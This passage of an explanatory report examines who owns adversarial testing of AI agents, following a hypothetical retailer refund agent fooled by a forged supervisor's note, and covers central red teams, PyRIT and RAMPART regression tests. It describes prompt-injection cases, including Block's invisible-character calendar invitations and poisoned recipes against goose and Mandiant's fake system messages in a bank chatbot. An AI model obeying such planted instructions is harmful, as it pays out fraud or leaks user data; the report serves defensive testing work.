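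Even people who knew about attacks had other goals to meet. One said project schedules were so short that they left no time or energy for defences. Another, whose models served a bank, said accuracy was too important to give up, so the security staff would have to adapt. Drawing on earlier research into software teams, Mink and colleagues warn that when nobody explicitly assigns security tasks, people tend to prioritise the tasks they have been assigned. An engineer can postpone an unassigned security test without anyone noticing or asking for an explanation, as they would if the test were assigned.

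The interviews can't show that the causes work in this order. Managers who care little about attacks may neither assign the work nor leave time for it, in which case unclear responsibility results from low priority. The study may also overstate how isolated the teams were. Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and freelancers probably know less than permanent staff about who does what in a client's company.

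### Who is likely to notice the gap

Someone has to know something about both ML and security to see that a test is missing. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of practitioners reported knowing about ML and 34.5% about security, but only 30% reported both. Their companies tended to have more protections if they had already suffered an incident, expected one, or had been running models in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Larger companies can afford specialists, but they also have more teams that might be doing the testing.

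These protections included documentation and incident response plans, so the survey doesn't show who was running tests. The link with past incidents could also run in reverse, because a company with an incident response plan is more likely to notice incidents.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that concern about attacks on ML was associated with a background in security but not with one in ML. This fits the other studies but adds little to them, because the survey covered only 12 professionals, recruited around 2023. Ten of them had worked with ML, which left only two for comparison. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for those of ML background. With so few people, one different answer could have changed the finding.

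### Teams that rent their models

A retailer that rents a language model still has machine learning, product and security teams, plus a supplier, even though it lacks the long chain of data and training teams that Mink and colleagues described.

Product managers have become a more obvious gap in responsibility. In earlier studies, engineers and ethics specialists described them as the people who decide what ships. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and found that some did nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it, most commonly at larger, more specialised companies. One product manager was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". At such a company, the engineers may be waiting for the product manager to raise a concern while the product manager takes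 their silence as approval.

Teams still have competing goals. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping. Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product management roles. 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant, and 37% said they lacked incentives. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, the least common of the eight practices listed. But the respondents included product marketers and people who only used generative AI in their daily work, so the rate for teams that ship agents could be quite different.

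In small companies, the problem is more the lack of a separate testing team than isolation between teams. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies with ties to a start-up accelerator. In 19 of them, developers tested the product as a side task, and only five had dedicated testers. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging the product. The survey asked about testing in general, but attacks are easy to leave out when developers have little time to test.

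Building on another company's model also makes it harder to tell whose fault a failure is. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on other companies' models. These teams often had plenty of evidence that something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused it. Without knowing the cause, a team can't easily decide who should fix the problem. Ten of the 19 said they had to campaign inside their organisation for evaluation work, which suggests that it wasn't clearly part of anyone's job. This study, too, was about product quality in general.

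Companies still appear to rely on the supplier, though the evidence is thin. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on 15 industry interviews, describes companies that can't assure their clients that an AI system is secure because they can't be sure of their own vendor's security. These companies recognize the gap, but a retailer may instead read the supplier's safety results and conclude that its own agent is safe. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) explains that this doesn't follow because a product adds tools, permissions and stored data, which can create new ways to fail or make an old failure more harmful. The supplier may have tested thousands of injections, but not against the retailer's refund rules.

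Connected tools add another outside party. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for linking AI agents to external tools, and some websites list hundreds of these tools for developers to install. In a user study for *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), 80% of participants, apparently 16 of 20 people, thought these websites should act as security gatekeepers. The paper's experiment showed that the websites often could not check new listings thoroughly.

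Developers can also rely on the model for security. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts AI agents with cloud services, where provider and customer usually agree in writing on who secures what. It argues that agent developers often leave security to vague prompt instructions or to users who can't judge the risk. The retailer is relying on the prompt in this way if no code checks that the model follows its instruction to refund only late or damaged orders.

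None of these recent studies repeats the questions that Mink and colleagues asked, so we can't tell whether fewer companies now have nobody responsible for handling attacks. Some have made progress, such as the large firms in HackerOne's survey that had formally assigned the testing. Both the older and newer studies provide good evidence that people expect someone else to do the testing. The newer studies offer less evidence that ML teams are isolated from security teams, mainly because they didn't examine this.

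### How every team can think the refund agent is covered

If the supplier announces that it will retire the refund agent's model version in six weeks, the retailer must switch to a newer one, and somebody should test whether the forged supervisor's note works on it. Each party can reasonably assume that someone else will run this test.

| Party | What it has done | Why it thinks someone else covers the attack |
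|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Attacked the new model with many general injections | Only the retailer knows its refund rules, so the retailer must test them |
| ML team | Compared the new model with the old one on 2,000 past tickets | The supplier has tested for injections, and attacks on the application are security work |
| Product team | Took the agent through a security review before launch | Security approved the agent, and the ML team approves each new model |
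| Security team | Scans code changes and has the website attacked once a year | The ML team evaluates every model before the company adopts it |

Each of these beliefs would be correct at some company. At this one, the ML team finds that the new model answers slightly more tickets correctly and announces that it has "evaluated and approved" the model. The ML team means that the answers were good, but the product manager and the security team assume that the evaluation included testing with attacks. The 2,000 past tickets came from ordinary customers, so they contain few forged notes, if any. The code scanner reports nothing because the only change is a model name in a settings file.

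If a director asks whether anyone has tested the new model, staff will truthfully say yes because everyone has done their assigned work, even though no one has tried the forged note on it.

Suppose an accountant notices odd refunds a month later. The product team says the new model ignores the refund rule. The ML team blames the line about colleagues' approvals that the product manager added to the prompt. To find the cause, someone could run the forged note many times on each of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt. If the attack works on both models but only with the new prompt, the prompt is the likely cause. But it may work only when the new model and new prompt are used together, in which case both teams are partly right. Someone has to run this comparison before the supplier switches off the old model, and no one has been assigned that job either.

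### What changes when someone is named

Mink and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning responsibility for attacks on ML, whatever else a company does. They also suggest security champions, ML team members who promote security within their team and keep in touch with the security team. Champions have improved security habits in ordinary software teams, but they may lack the expertise or time to build defences. Mink and colleagues would therefore add a specialist in ML security or, if that costs too much, someone on the security team who understands ML. But earlier research found that other people may stop thinking about security once a company has a designated expert, so everyone, including the specialist, needs a defined share of the work.

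In the position paper *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) proposed dividing responsibility by the point of attack. Software developers would handle manipulated inputs, network and IT security staff would protect communication channels and operating systems, and data scientists would deal with tampering inside the model. The scheme predates agents like the retailer's and doesn't fully cover the forged note. The note arrives as a manipulated input, succeeds because of how the model reads text, and does its damage through a refund tool, so each team could check its own part and find nothing wrong. Gupta and Dasgupta assign attackers who keep adjusting their attempts to both data scientists and network staff, which again leaves it unclear who is responsible. They call for coordinated planning among all these roles but don't say who should coordinate it.

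A written policy may help to settle such questions. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing, after adjustment for company size and industry. The difference in likelihood is somewhat smaller. If 2% of people without a policy had done such testing, the odds would imply about 23% of those with one, an elevenfold difference. The policy itself probably accounts for only part of this very large difference, because organisations that take testing seriously are also more likely to write policies.

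Some companies divide the work clearly. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One was responsible for red-teaming procedures and regularly checked that the company's controls were up to date. Another ran safety tests before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and a third classified reported failures by severity. Together, these three covered several tasks that nobody had taken on for the refund agent. The researchers chose these people because they did such work, so the example shows that the arrangement is possible but not how common it is. All three had jobs in AI governance or risk, and it isn't clear from their job descriptions who fixed the problems they found.

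Continuous testing can lack an owner even when a company has named testers, because their duty may end at launch. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it, including three engineers who doubled as red teamers. The testing often took place after the product was finished and just before its release. If the testers' duty ends there, nobody is responsible for trying the forged note when the supplier replaces the model.

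## Testing by security departments and central AI red teams

The retailer could make its security department responsible for attacks on AI products, including the forged note. Some large companies have gone further and set up an AI red team, a dedicated group that attacks the company's AI systems and reports what it finds. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) lists such teams at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations, launched Microsoft's.

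### How a central team works

A central team can't attack every product, so it has to choose. Microsoft reserves its AI Red Team for new technologies and situations where a failure would have a high impact. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team then starts from the possible damage and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the refund agent, the damage would be money paid out on a false claim.

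The team then narrows the list of attacks based on what the system can do and where people use it. A small model may be unable to read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so there's little point in testing it with instructions encoded that way. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the second use deserves far more of the team's time.

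The team also needs a system to attack. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the Microsoft team's operations, says in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team works with product developers before anything reaches users. At the retailer, the security team would ask for a copy of the agent with the real prompt and refund tool, connected to fake orders and a payment system that moves no money.

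The copy should include the tools, because many attacks depend on them. A test of the model alone would have missed an attack that testers carried out in one Microsoft operation. They wrote injections in a language that was rare in the model's training data and got the application to reveal its internal functions. They used another injection to generate a script that called those functions, then ran the script and extracted private user data.

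Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as ones computed from a model's internals. Their team also uses PyRIT, a free tool it developed, to produce variations of an attack, run them in bulk and score the results.

The team describes each attack by who would carry it out, the steps needed to reproduce it, the weakness it exploits and the harm it causes. The red team only identifies risks, then hands them to product teams, which develop the protections. Westerhoff compares the red team to an indicator light and the product developers to the mechanic.

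The handover is easiest when developers already know how to make the repair. One red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, which allowed a malicious file to reach internal systems. The service's developers updated the library and isolated it from the network. The forged note has no such repair, so the retailer would need several rounds of attacks and fixes, with the attackers returning each time.

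### How Microsoft divides the work

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), product teams make baseline assessments of their own products' risks and protections. Staff answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an internal tool directs them to the requirements for that release's level of risk. Central teams add their own tests for high-impact technologies.

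In these central tests, the AI Red Team looks for new ways to make a system fail, while shared measurement uses benchmarks and automated evaluations to count known types of failure. At the retailer, a red team might invent the forged note, and a measurement team would record how often it works on each new model version. Microsoft also hired ten outside firms for general AI risk and red-team work and worked with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons.

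Development teams do much of the testing, even on sensitive products. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, became generally available in June 2026. Because it can take actions, it required a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft's extra check for high-impact uses. The AI Red Team helped identify the main risks, including prompt injection, but the team developing Cowork ran the evaluations that Microsoft describes. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no rate or baseline for comparison.

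### About four operations per 100 releases

In 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, about 1.5 times as many as the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases. That is about 4 operations per 100 releases, but it doesn't mean the team attacked 4% of them.

One reason is that the periods overlap by only six months. If operations kept growing at the same rate, the team would have run about 122 in the later period (100 times the square root of 1.5), or 5 per 100 releases. Another reason is that one operation can cover several products. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, or roughly 1.25 products per operation. Both adjustments together raise the figure to about 6 products per 100 releases.

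Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. An attack on a widely used model may expose a weakness in hundreds of features, but a single product may also need several operations. The figure of 2,500 is also imprecise, because Microsoft variously describes what it counts as releases, product and feature reviews, and cases submitted for guidance. Many could be small changes to products the red team had already attacked.

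Even so, the red team can't have attacked more than a small minority of releases individually, and it would struggle to cover even the most sensitive ones. Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases in the same 12 months. If every operation had tested a different one, the team would have covered between a fifth and a third of them. Not all of these cases need a red team, because the criteria concern effects such as physical injury or loss of legal rights, which often don't involve an attacker.

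If the team chooses well, a few operations could still cover much of the risk. Choosing is harder after launch. The refund agent would probably attract attention when it was new because it pays out money. But when a product manager added a line about colleagues' approvals, it would look like routine editing, and nobody would think to call in a specialist team.

### Google's AI Red Team

Google has an AI Red Team alongside its traditional red team, which attacks the company's systems in general. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that the two work together when an attack on AI first requires access to an internal system. The traditional team can break in, and the AI specialists can continue from there. Microsoft's two red teams are also separate organisations, though CSO Online reports that AI agents are bringing them closer together.

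Google's team starts each exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It draws on threat intelligence from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on the work of colleagues who test for abusive content, and on research from Google DeepMind. Daniel Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, compares attacks on AI to social engineering, in which an attacker persuades a person to break the rules. The forged supervisor's note would fool some new employees for much the same reason it fools the agent. Many attacks on AI, including prompt injection, don't require advanced mathematics.

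The team works under strict rules of engagement:

- It may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages.
- It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone.
- It may not touch real customer data, even when a flaw would expose it, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack.
- It must keep a detailed log of everything it does.

The log protects the testers if someone questions their actions, and it helps defenders distinguish the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides use it to work out what the defenders missed. A retailer that adopted these rules could attack its own agent using invented customers, but the model supplier's servers would be off limits.

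Google shares the results with the relevant teams as "attack narratives". A story about a fake customer collecting $150 may persuade a product manager more than a failure rate would. But the retailer can't re-run a story when the supplier changes the model, so somebody has to turn it into a regression test. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't say who does this at Google.

### Accounts from other companies

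*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes how the offensive security team at Block, a payments company, attacked goose, an open-source agent that Block developed and its employees use for coding and other work. The team wanted to take over an employee's laptop and needed three campaigns to do so.

In the first campaign, the team sent employees calendar invitations containing instructions in invisible characters. If someone asked goose about the day's meetings, the agent was supposed to read the instructions and download a program. Google Calendar limited the team to about 50 invitations a day, and after about five days no employee's agent had followed the instructions. Employees could choose among many models, and an attack tuned for one might fail on another. An update to the calendar extension then made the attack even less reliable.

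The second campaign used a poisoned "recipe", a shareable set of instructions for goose. Employees joined what looked like an internal training session and ran the recipe, but a typo stopped the download. Finally, the attackers contacted the goose developers and pretended to have found a bug in how recipes handled Arabic text. An employee ran the recipe while investigating, and the program started. Block's detection team noticed the activity and isolated the laptop.

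If the exercise had ended after the first week, Block might have concluded that goose was safe. The attackers' findings also led to repairs. The attackers worked with the developers to make goose display a recipe's instructions and remove invisible characters. Block also changed its calendar settings, and the detection team improved its monitoring. It probably helped that the attackers took part in the repairs and had fooled someone working on goose. Block recommends regular exercises but doesn't mention keeping these attacks as regression tests.

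A company without its own red team can hire an outside team to do similar work. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes Mandiant's test of a banking chatbot before launch. With each message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation back to the server in a form the customer could edit. The testers inserted fake system messages into this history. The model treated them as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also found an ordinary database flaw that gave them control of the database server. Mandiant sells such tests and doesn't name the bank, but the attack is believable and closely resembles the forged supervisor's note.

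Sometimes the engineers who build a product also have to act as its red team. *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, a personal blog post, describes taking three engineers off feature work for two weeks to attack their own document-processing product, which had been sold to financial firms for about six months. Earlier tests had covered the infrastructure and the login system but not the use of the language model. This is only one person's account, but a medium-sized retailer could easily end up in the same position.

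### The case for giving security the job

The best argument for putting security in charge is that the builders have a stake in the result. If the product manager tests the new line about colleagues' approvals and it fails, the manager has to withdraw their own idea and perhaps delay a launch. The security team has no launch to protect. In *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming*, Givre compares this to ordinary software, where companies don't rely on developers to check their own code for injection flaws.

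Security staff also have more practice at thinking like attackers, which Givre considers the hardest skill to teach. AI engineers tend to ask whether a model will produce harmful content, while attackers want to know whether a document can make an agent do something that helps them. Givre thinks security staff need to learn only a limited set of things about AI, such as how an application assembles its prompt and how to assess an attack that works four times in ten. Givre sells this training and so has a commercial interest in the claim, but Fabian also thinks an attacker's mindset matters most.

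Givre expects anyone who has studied SQL injection to recognise prompt injection immediately. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against this comparison in its post. Both can be right if the comparison helps people find the weakness but misleads them about how to fix it. In that case, experience with older software prepares people better for writing attacks than for choosing fixes.

A central team also sees more products than any one product team. In Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, Westerhoff says the team examines everything from individual features to frontier models. If the forged note worked on the refund agent, the retailer's security team could try a version of it that afternoon on the product-search assistant and the meeting summariser, which the refund team might not know about.

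Pooling the work also makes it affordable to hire people with rare skills. Microsoft's team includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, according to CSO Online, and one of its leaders wrote in SC Media in 2025 that its members spoke 17 languages. The retailer doesn't need a bioweapons specialist, but it may well receive tickets in several languages and need testers who can read them.

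Together, these arguments make a good case for having security staff choose threats and invent attacks. The evidence is mostly experience and common sense, since Microsoft, Google and Block don't compare what security staff and builders find in the same product.

Even in a separate department, a security team is independent only if it can choose its own targets and the product's managers can't call off its attacks. One tester told Ren and colleagues that leaders at first saw marketing potential in the fake weather disasters the team had generated during an attack, but later furiously ordered the team to stop because they wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win. Another tester worked from an assigned list of keywords and had no broader goal to discuss.

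### What a central team misses

Coverage is the most obvious limit. In *Who Secures AI When It Touches Every Security Team?* (2026), the training company OffSec argues that a few specialists can't make every design decision or investigate every alert. OffSec sells courses for whole security departments, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Givre does in its own. But Microsoft's figures support OffSec's point about capacity, since even a large specialist team carries out only a few operations for every hundred releases.

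Central teams lack some kinds of expertise as well. Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) that no single internal team can fully supply the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge the work requires. It has funded 18 university labs and is building a network of outside specialists to take part in red teaming. These measures should help Microsoft find unfamiliar problems, but they do less for routinely repeating known attacks after each change. Microsoft also offers product engineers tools such as RAMPART for that work.

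Testers who work far from the product make different mistakes. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* describes security teams trying to protect systems that they didn't design and sometimes didn't know about. At the retailer, a tester might report a permitted goodwill refund as a successful attack, or overlook an expensive failure that involves no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. Someone who knows the real policy is more likely to think of testing for that kind of failure.

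*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore recommends mixed teams, in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model and specialists in the product's field judge the effects. It also warns against treating red teaming as a contest to find clever ways of breaking the system. For the refund agent, a mixed team could simply mean that someone from customer service reviews the security team's scenarios before the attacks begin.

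Even good findings may not lead to changes. Ren and colleagues note that testing just before release makes it hard to use the results in the product's design. A team that only identifies risks also depends on other people to fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points out that organisations don't have to address every risk a red team finds. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which ones to leave. Without a record of that decision, the retailer can't tell whether it accepted a risk or nobody read the report.

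Microsoft publishes the number of operations its red team has run, but neither Microsoft nor Google publishes the share of findings that product teams fixed. The number of operations measures the red team's effort, which could increase without making products safer.

Suppose the retailer's security team tries the forged note 100 times in March and obtains 12 refunds. The product team rewrites the prompt, and a second round produces only one. In June the supplier replaces the model while the security team is busy with the new warehouse system. The March report contains the exact text of the attack, but it is useful in June only if someone on the product team can rerun the attack without waiting for the security team.

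## Tests written and maintained by product engineers

The retailer's product engineers could store the forged note as a regression test and run it themselves whenever the agent changes. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free framework for writing such tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes a deliberate reversal of the usual arrangement: engineers write the tests, run them and "treat failures like any other bug". (Clarity, released alongside RAMPART, helps teams question a design before they write any code.)

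### How RAMPART differs from PyRIT

Microsoft built RAMPART on top of PyRIT, the toolkit its AI Red Team uses to attack products in bulk. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of parts that testers can combine. Datasets hold hostile prompts, converters disguise them (for example, by translating them or turning them into Morse code), scorers evaluate the replies, and orchestrators assemble these parts into an attack. In one demonstration, the researchers used PyRIT against Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot wizard into revealing a password. A language model wrote the attacks, revised them after each reply and got through the first four levels.

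PyRIT's components were designed for red teamers, who probe a system to find out what is wrong with it. A product engineer usually has a narrower question, such as whether a recent change brought back a known problem, and PyRIT needs extra work to answer it. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post by a Microsoft engineer, calls PyRIT a research library and explains how to write a wrapper that loads the settings, runs the attacks and reports to the CI system whether the agent passed.

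The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) points to a larger gap. PyRIT tests how a model responds to an attack but doesn't itself run an agent's tools or check the agent's permissions. A red teamer could use it to send the forged note to the refund agent and read the reply, but would have to check the refund log separately to see whether any money went out.

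RAMPART can check the tool calls directly. Its tests run in pytest, a common testing tool for Python, so engineers can keep them beside the product's ordinary tests. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, it comes with one type of attack, injection through material the agent reads, though teams can add others. Engineers can connect RAMPART to any agent that Python code can reach, so a former Microsoft employee's claim to IT Brew that users have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem seems overstated. However, the ready-made connector Microsoft mentions for planting hostile text is for its own OneDrive.

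### From red-team report to stored test

To turn the forged note in the security team's March report into a test, a product engineer first writes an adapter, a short program that passes messages to the agent and reports which tools the agent called. The retailer needs to write the adapter only once.

The engineer then specifies where to plant the attack, what harmless request will make the agent read it, and which action is forbidden. For the forged note, the engineer specifies a ticket about a parcel that arrived on time and intact, a request to handle the next ticket, and a ban on refunding that order. According to Microsoft's *XPIA* (short for "cross-prompt injection attack"), RAMPART then plants the text, waits until the agent can find it, sends the request, checks each reply for the forbidden action, and removes the text afterwards, even if the test crashes.

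The engineer has to define failure more precisely than the red team did. If the refund tool checks the courier's record before paying, a fooled agent may call the tool and be refused. RAMPART can look for the call or, if the adapter reports it, for the payment. The number of calls shows how easily an attacker can fool the model, but the retailer loses money only when a payment goes through. Both are worth recording because the courier check might break one day.

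An agent that refused every refund would pass the forged-note test, so the engineer also needs a test in which a customer whose vase really is broken asks for a refund and should get one. RAMPART calls this kind of test a probe.

A faulty adapter can hide unsafe behavior from a test. If an engineer declares that the adapter can see only the agent's replies, RAMPART marks an apparently safe run as undetermined when it has observed no tool calls. But if the engineer declares that the adapter reports tool calls and then forgets to pass them on, the test would mark the agent safe even while it issued refunds, under the rules in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* cautions engineers that an empty list means "no observations".

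The engineer can catch this mistake by telling a test copy of the agent to trust any supervisor's note and confirming that the test then fails. Bhardwaj (2026) recommends a systematic version of this check, called mutation testing, in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression testing of agents. A team deliberately damages the prompt, tools, model or context and counts how many of the damaged versions its tests detect.

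### From a failed run to a repair

In April, the product manager proposes the line about colleagues' approvals. The CI system runs the forged-note test ten times on the new prompt, and the agent issues a refund in three of the runs. RAMPART's summary shows which runs failed and the refund call that revealed each failure.

An engineer asks the product manager what the line was for, then changes it so that the agent looks for approvals in the retailer's own case records and ignores any that appear in a ticket. Before accepting the repair, the engineer reruns the original note and a batch of reworded versions, because a new prompt may block one wording but not another. Engineers can use RAMPART to generate variants, run them and check the tool calls, but people have to diagnose the problem and choose the repair.

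Microsoft's incident response team has worked in a similar way. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar says the team generated 100 variants of a reported vulnerability, then engineers added protections and tested them against all the variants. He says work that would have taken experts weeks now takes hours. Kumar leads the team responsible for RAMPART, and the article doesn't give success rates before and after the repair, so his account is better evidence of speed than of how well the repair held.

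The retailer's test ran in April because the prompt was stored in the same repository as the code. If product managers edit the prompt through an administration page, the change won't trigger the test unless an engineer connects that page to CI.

### What an 80% rule allows

RAMPART can repeat a test because, as Siva Kumar told IT Brew, an agent may refuse an attack twice and comply the third time. One example rule in Microsoft's announcement requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs.

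An agent that resists the forged note 70% of the time should fail under this rule, but it has a 38% chance of passing a ten-run test, which requires at least eight safe runs. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight safe runs, each with a probability of 0.7⁸ × 0.3², for a total of 23.3%. The chances of nine safe runs (12.1%) and ten (2.8%) make up the rest. An agent that resists 90% of the time should pass, but it fails the ten-run test about 7% of the time. With 50 runs, the chance of wrongly passing the first agent falls to about 8%, and the chance of wrongly failing the second falls to about 1%.

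A retailer with 100 tests will see many more false alarms. If the agent is safe 90% of the time on every test and each test is run ten times, about seven tests will fail by chance, and there is less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that none will. Even with 50 runs each, there is a 61% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the results are independent.

| Runs per test | Safe runs needed | Agent safe 70% of the time passes | Agent safe 90% of the time fails | At least one false alarm in 100 tests |
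|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 34% | 27% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 53% | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 40 | 8% | 1% | 61% |

The three-run row matters because Microsoft's examples include tests with three runs and an 80% threshold. Two safe runs out of three is 67%, so the agent has to pass all three.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by rerunning only the failed tests, 50 times each. This takes roughly 1,350 runs instead of 5,000 and cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 6%. However, it also gives the agent that is safe only 70% of the time a second chance to pass, so that agent passes 43% of the time instead of 38%.

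### The released version is stricter

In the released version of RAMPART, a group of runs passes only if no run is unsafe *and* the share of safe runs reaches the threshold, according to the code in Microsoft's *API Reference*. One refund in ten runs therefore fails the test even with the threshold at 80%, contrary to what the announcement suggests. The threshold only limits how many runs may crash or end without a clear verdict. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* states both conditions but also explains the 80% setting as a way to accept less than perfect consistency, so an engineer could easily misread the setting.

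Under this stricter rule, the agent that is safe 70% of the time passes a ten-run test only 3% of the time, but the agent that is safe 90% of the time now fails it 65% of the time.

Going from 10 runs to 50 makes the verdict more accurate under the 80% rule, but under the stricter rule it mainly makes the test harder to pass. An agent that is safe 99% of the time then passes a 10-run test 90% of the time but a 50-run test only about 60% of the time, so a manager who asks for more runs to reduce false alarms would get more failures.

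A team that wants an 80% rule could calculate the percentage from RAMPART's report files, but it would also have to change how CI decides whether to pass the build. Microsoft's *CI Integration* explains that each run counts as a separate pytest test and that RAMPART doesn't change pytest's exit codes, so one unsafe run would normally fail the build.

### Who sets the threshold and the number of runs

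The threshold and the number of runs determine how much fraud the retailer will tolerate, although they look like technical settings. In March, before any repair, the agent paid out on 12 of 100 forged notes. If that was its true rate, it would pass a ten-run test 89% of the time under the 80% rule and 28% of the time under the rule in the released code. By choosing the 80% rule, the retailer could therefore get a passing result most of the time without changing the agent.

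In RAMPART, whoever writes a test sets the pass threshold and the number of runs in a single line of code. The default threshold is 100%, and an engineer who lowers it or reduces the number of runs may believe this only fixes an unreliable test. The engineer can advise on how many runs are needed for a reliable result, but someone responsible for refund losses should decide what pass rate is acceptable.

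That person also needs to know that a pass may prove little. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The verdict depends on a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate of safe behaviour. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. With a threshold of 85%, 45 safe runs out of 50 is inconclusive, but 180 out of 200 is a pass.

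By this standard, even ten safe runs out of ten can't confirm that an agent is safe 80% of the time, because the interval extends down to 72%. That would take 16 safe runs out of 16. The retailer would need 381 runs without a refund to confirm that the agent resists the forged note 99% of the time. Few teams will do that many runs on every change, but they could do them for their most expensive risks before a new model goes live.

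Engineers can also weaken the rule by rerunning failed tests. They often do this in ordinary software when tests are "flaky", meaning that they pass or fail without any change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research attributing 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agent tests behave in much the same way, but here the variation may be the problem the test is meant to detect. Under the 80% rule, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time has a 76% chance of passing a ten-run test at least once in three tries. If engineers may rerun a failed test, they should combine the results of all the runs instead of keeping only the last set.

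### Keeping the tests current

When the supplier replaces the model in June, the retailer first has to notice the change. If the retailer selects the model by name in a settings file, changing the name can start the tests automatically. The ML team usually makes that change, so it should also be responsible for starting the tests if the automation fails. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, which is a good reason to run the most important tests every night as well.

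Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies write down the behaviour they depend on as a "production contract", group their tests by risk, and require each new model version to pass before customers use it. Their own trial used a web page that didn't show a fixed version number, so they had to identify versions by the visible model name and the time. If the supplier offers an interface that provides version numbers, the retailer should use it and store the number with every test result.

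The tests should compare the agent's actions rather than its wording, which will change with a new model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends applying the same checks to the old and new versions and then accepting the update or rolling it back. Small differences take many runs to detect. By Bhardwaj's formula, the retailer would need about 310 runs on each version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in safe runs from 99% to 95%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The retailer has to finish testing the old version before the supplier withdraws it.

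Expected behaviour changes too. When the refund limit rises to $300, an engineer should update any test that expects a person to approve a $250 refund. In the code, this update looks almost the same as changing a test because the agent keeps failing it, so the product manager should confirm the new policy in writing, and the engineer should link to that decision in the change.

Deleting a test needs stricter control than adding one, because a missing test triggers no alert. NHIMG's *Who should own known-risk AI evaluation cases in production?*, guidance from a site that sells security courses, proposes one named owner for the whole collection of tests. Security, product and AI platform staff can all contribute tests, but the owner decides when they run, what behaviour they expect and when to retire them, and records why a risk no longer matters. The guidance gives no data showing that this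 works better than shared ownership. A single owner still makes sense for the retailer, because the engineer whose release is held up by a failing test has the strongest temptation to delete it.

The tests' owner may come from the product team, as long as someone outside the team must approve deleting a test or loosening its threshold. Code repositories can usually enforce this by requiring that person's approval before anyone changes the relevant files.

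The framework needs maintenance as well. *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that version 1.0, released in July 2026, removed older programming interfaces and changed how PyRIT stores results, so existing scripts need updating. RAMPART protects its users from sudden changes like these because each release depends on one exact version of PyRIT, as Microsoft's *Release process* explains. But new attacks in PyRIT don't reach RAMPART users until Microsoft updates that dependency. The package page for Microsoft's *RAMPART* still listed version 0.1.0 as the only release in late November, so anyone who installed RAMPART then was probably getting a version of PyRIT from before July.

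### The case for engineers

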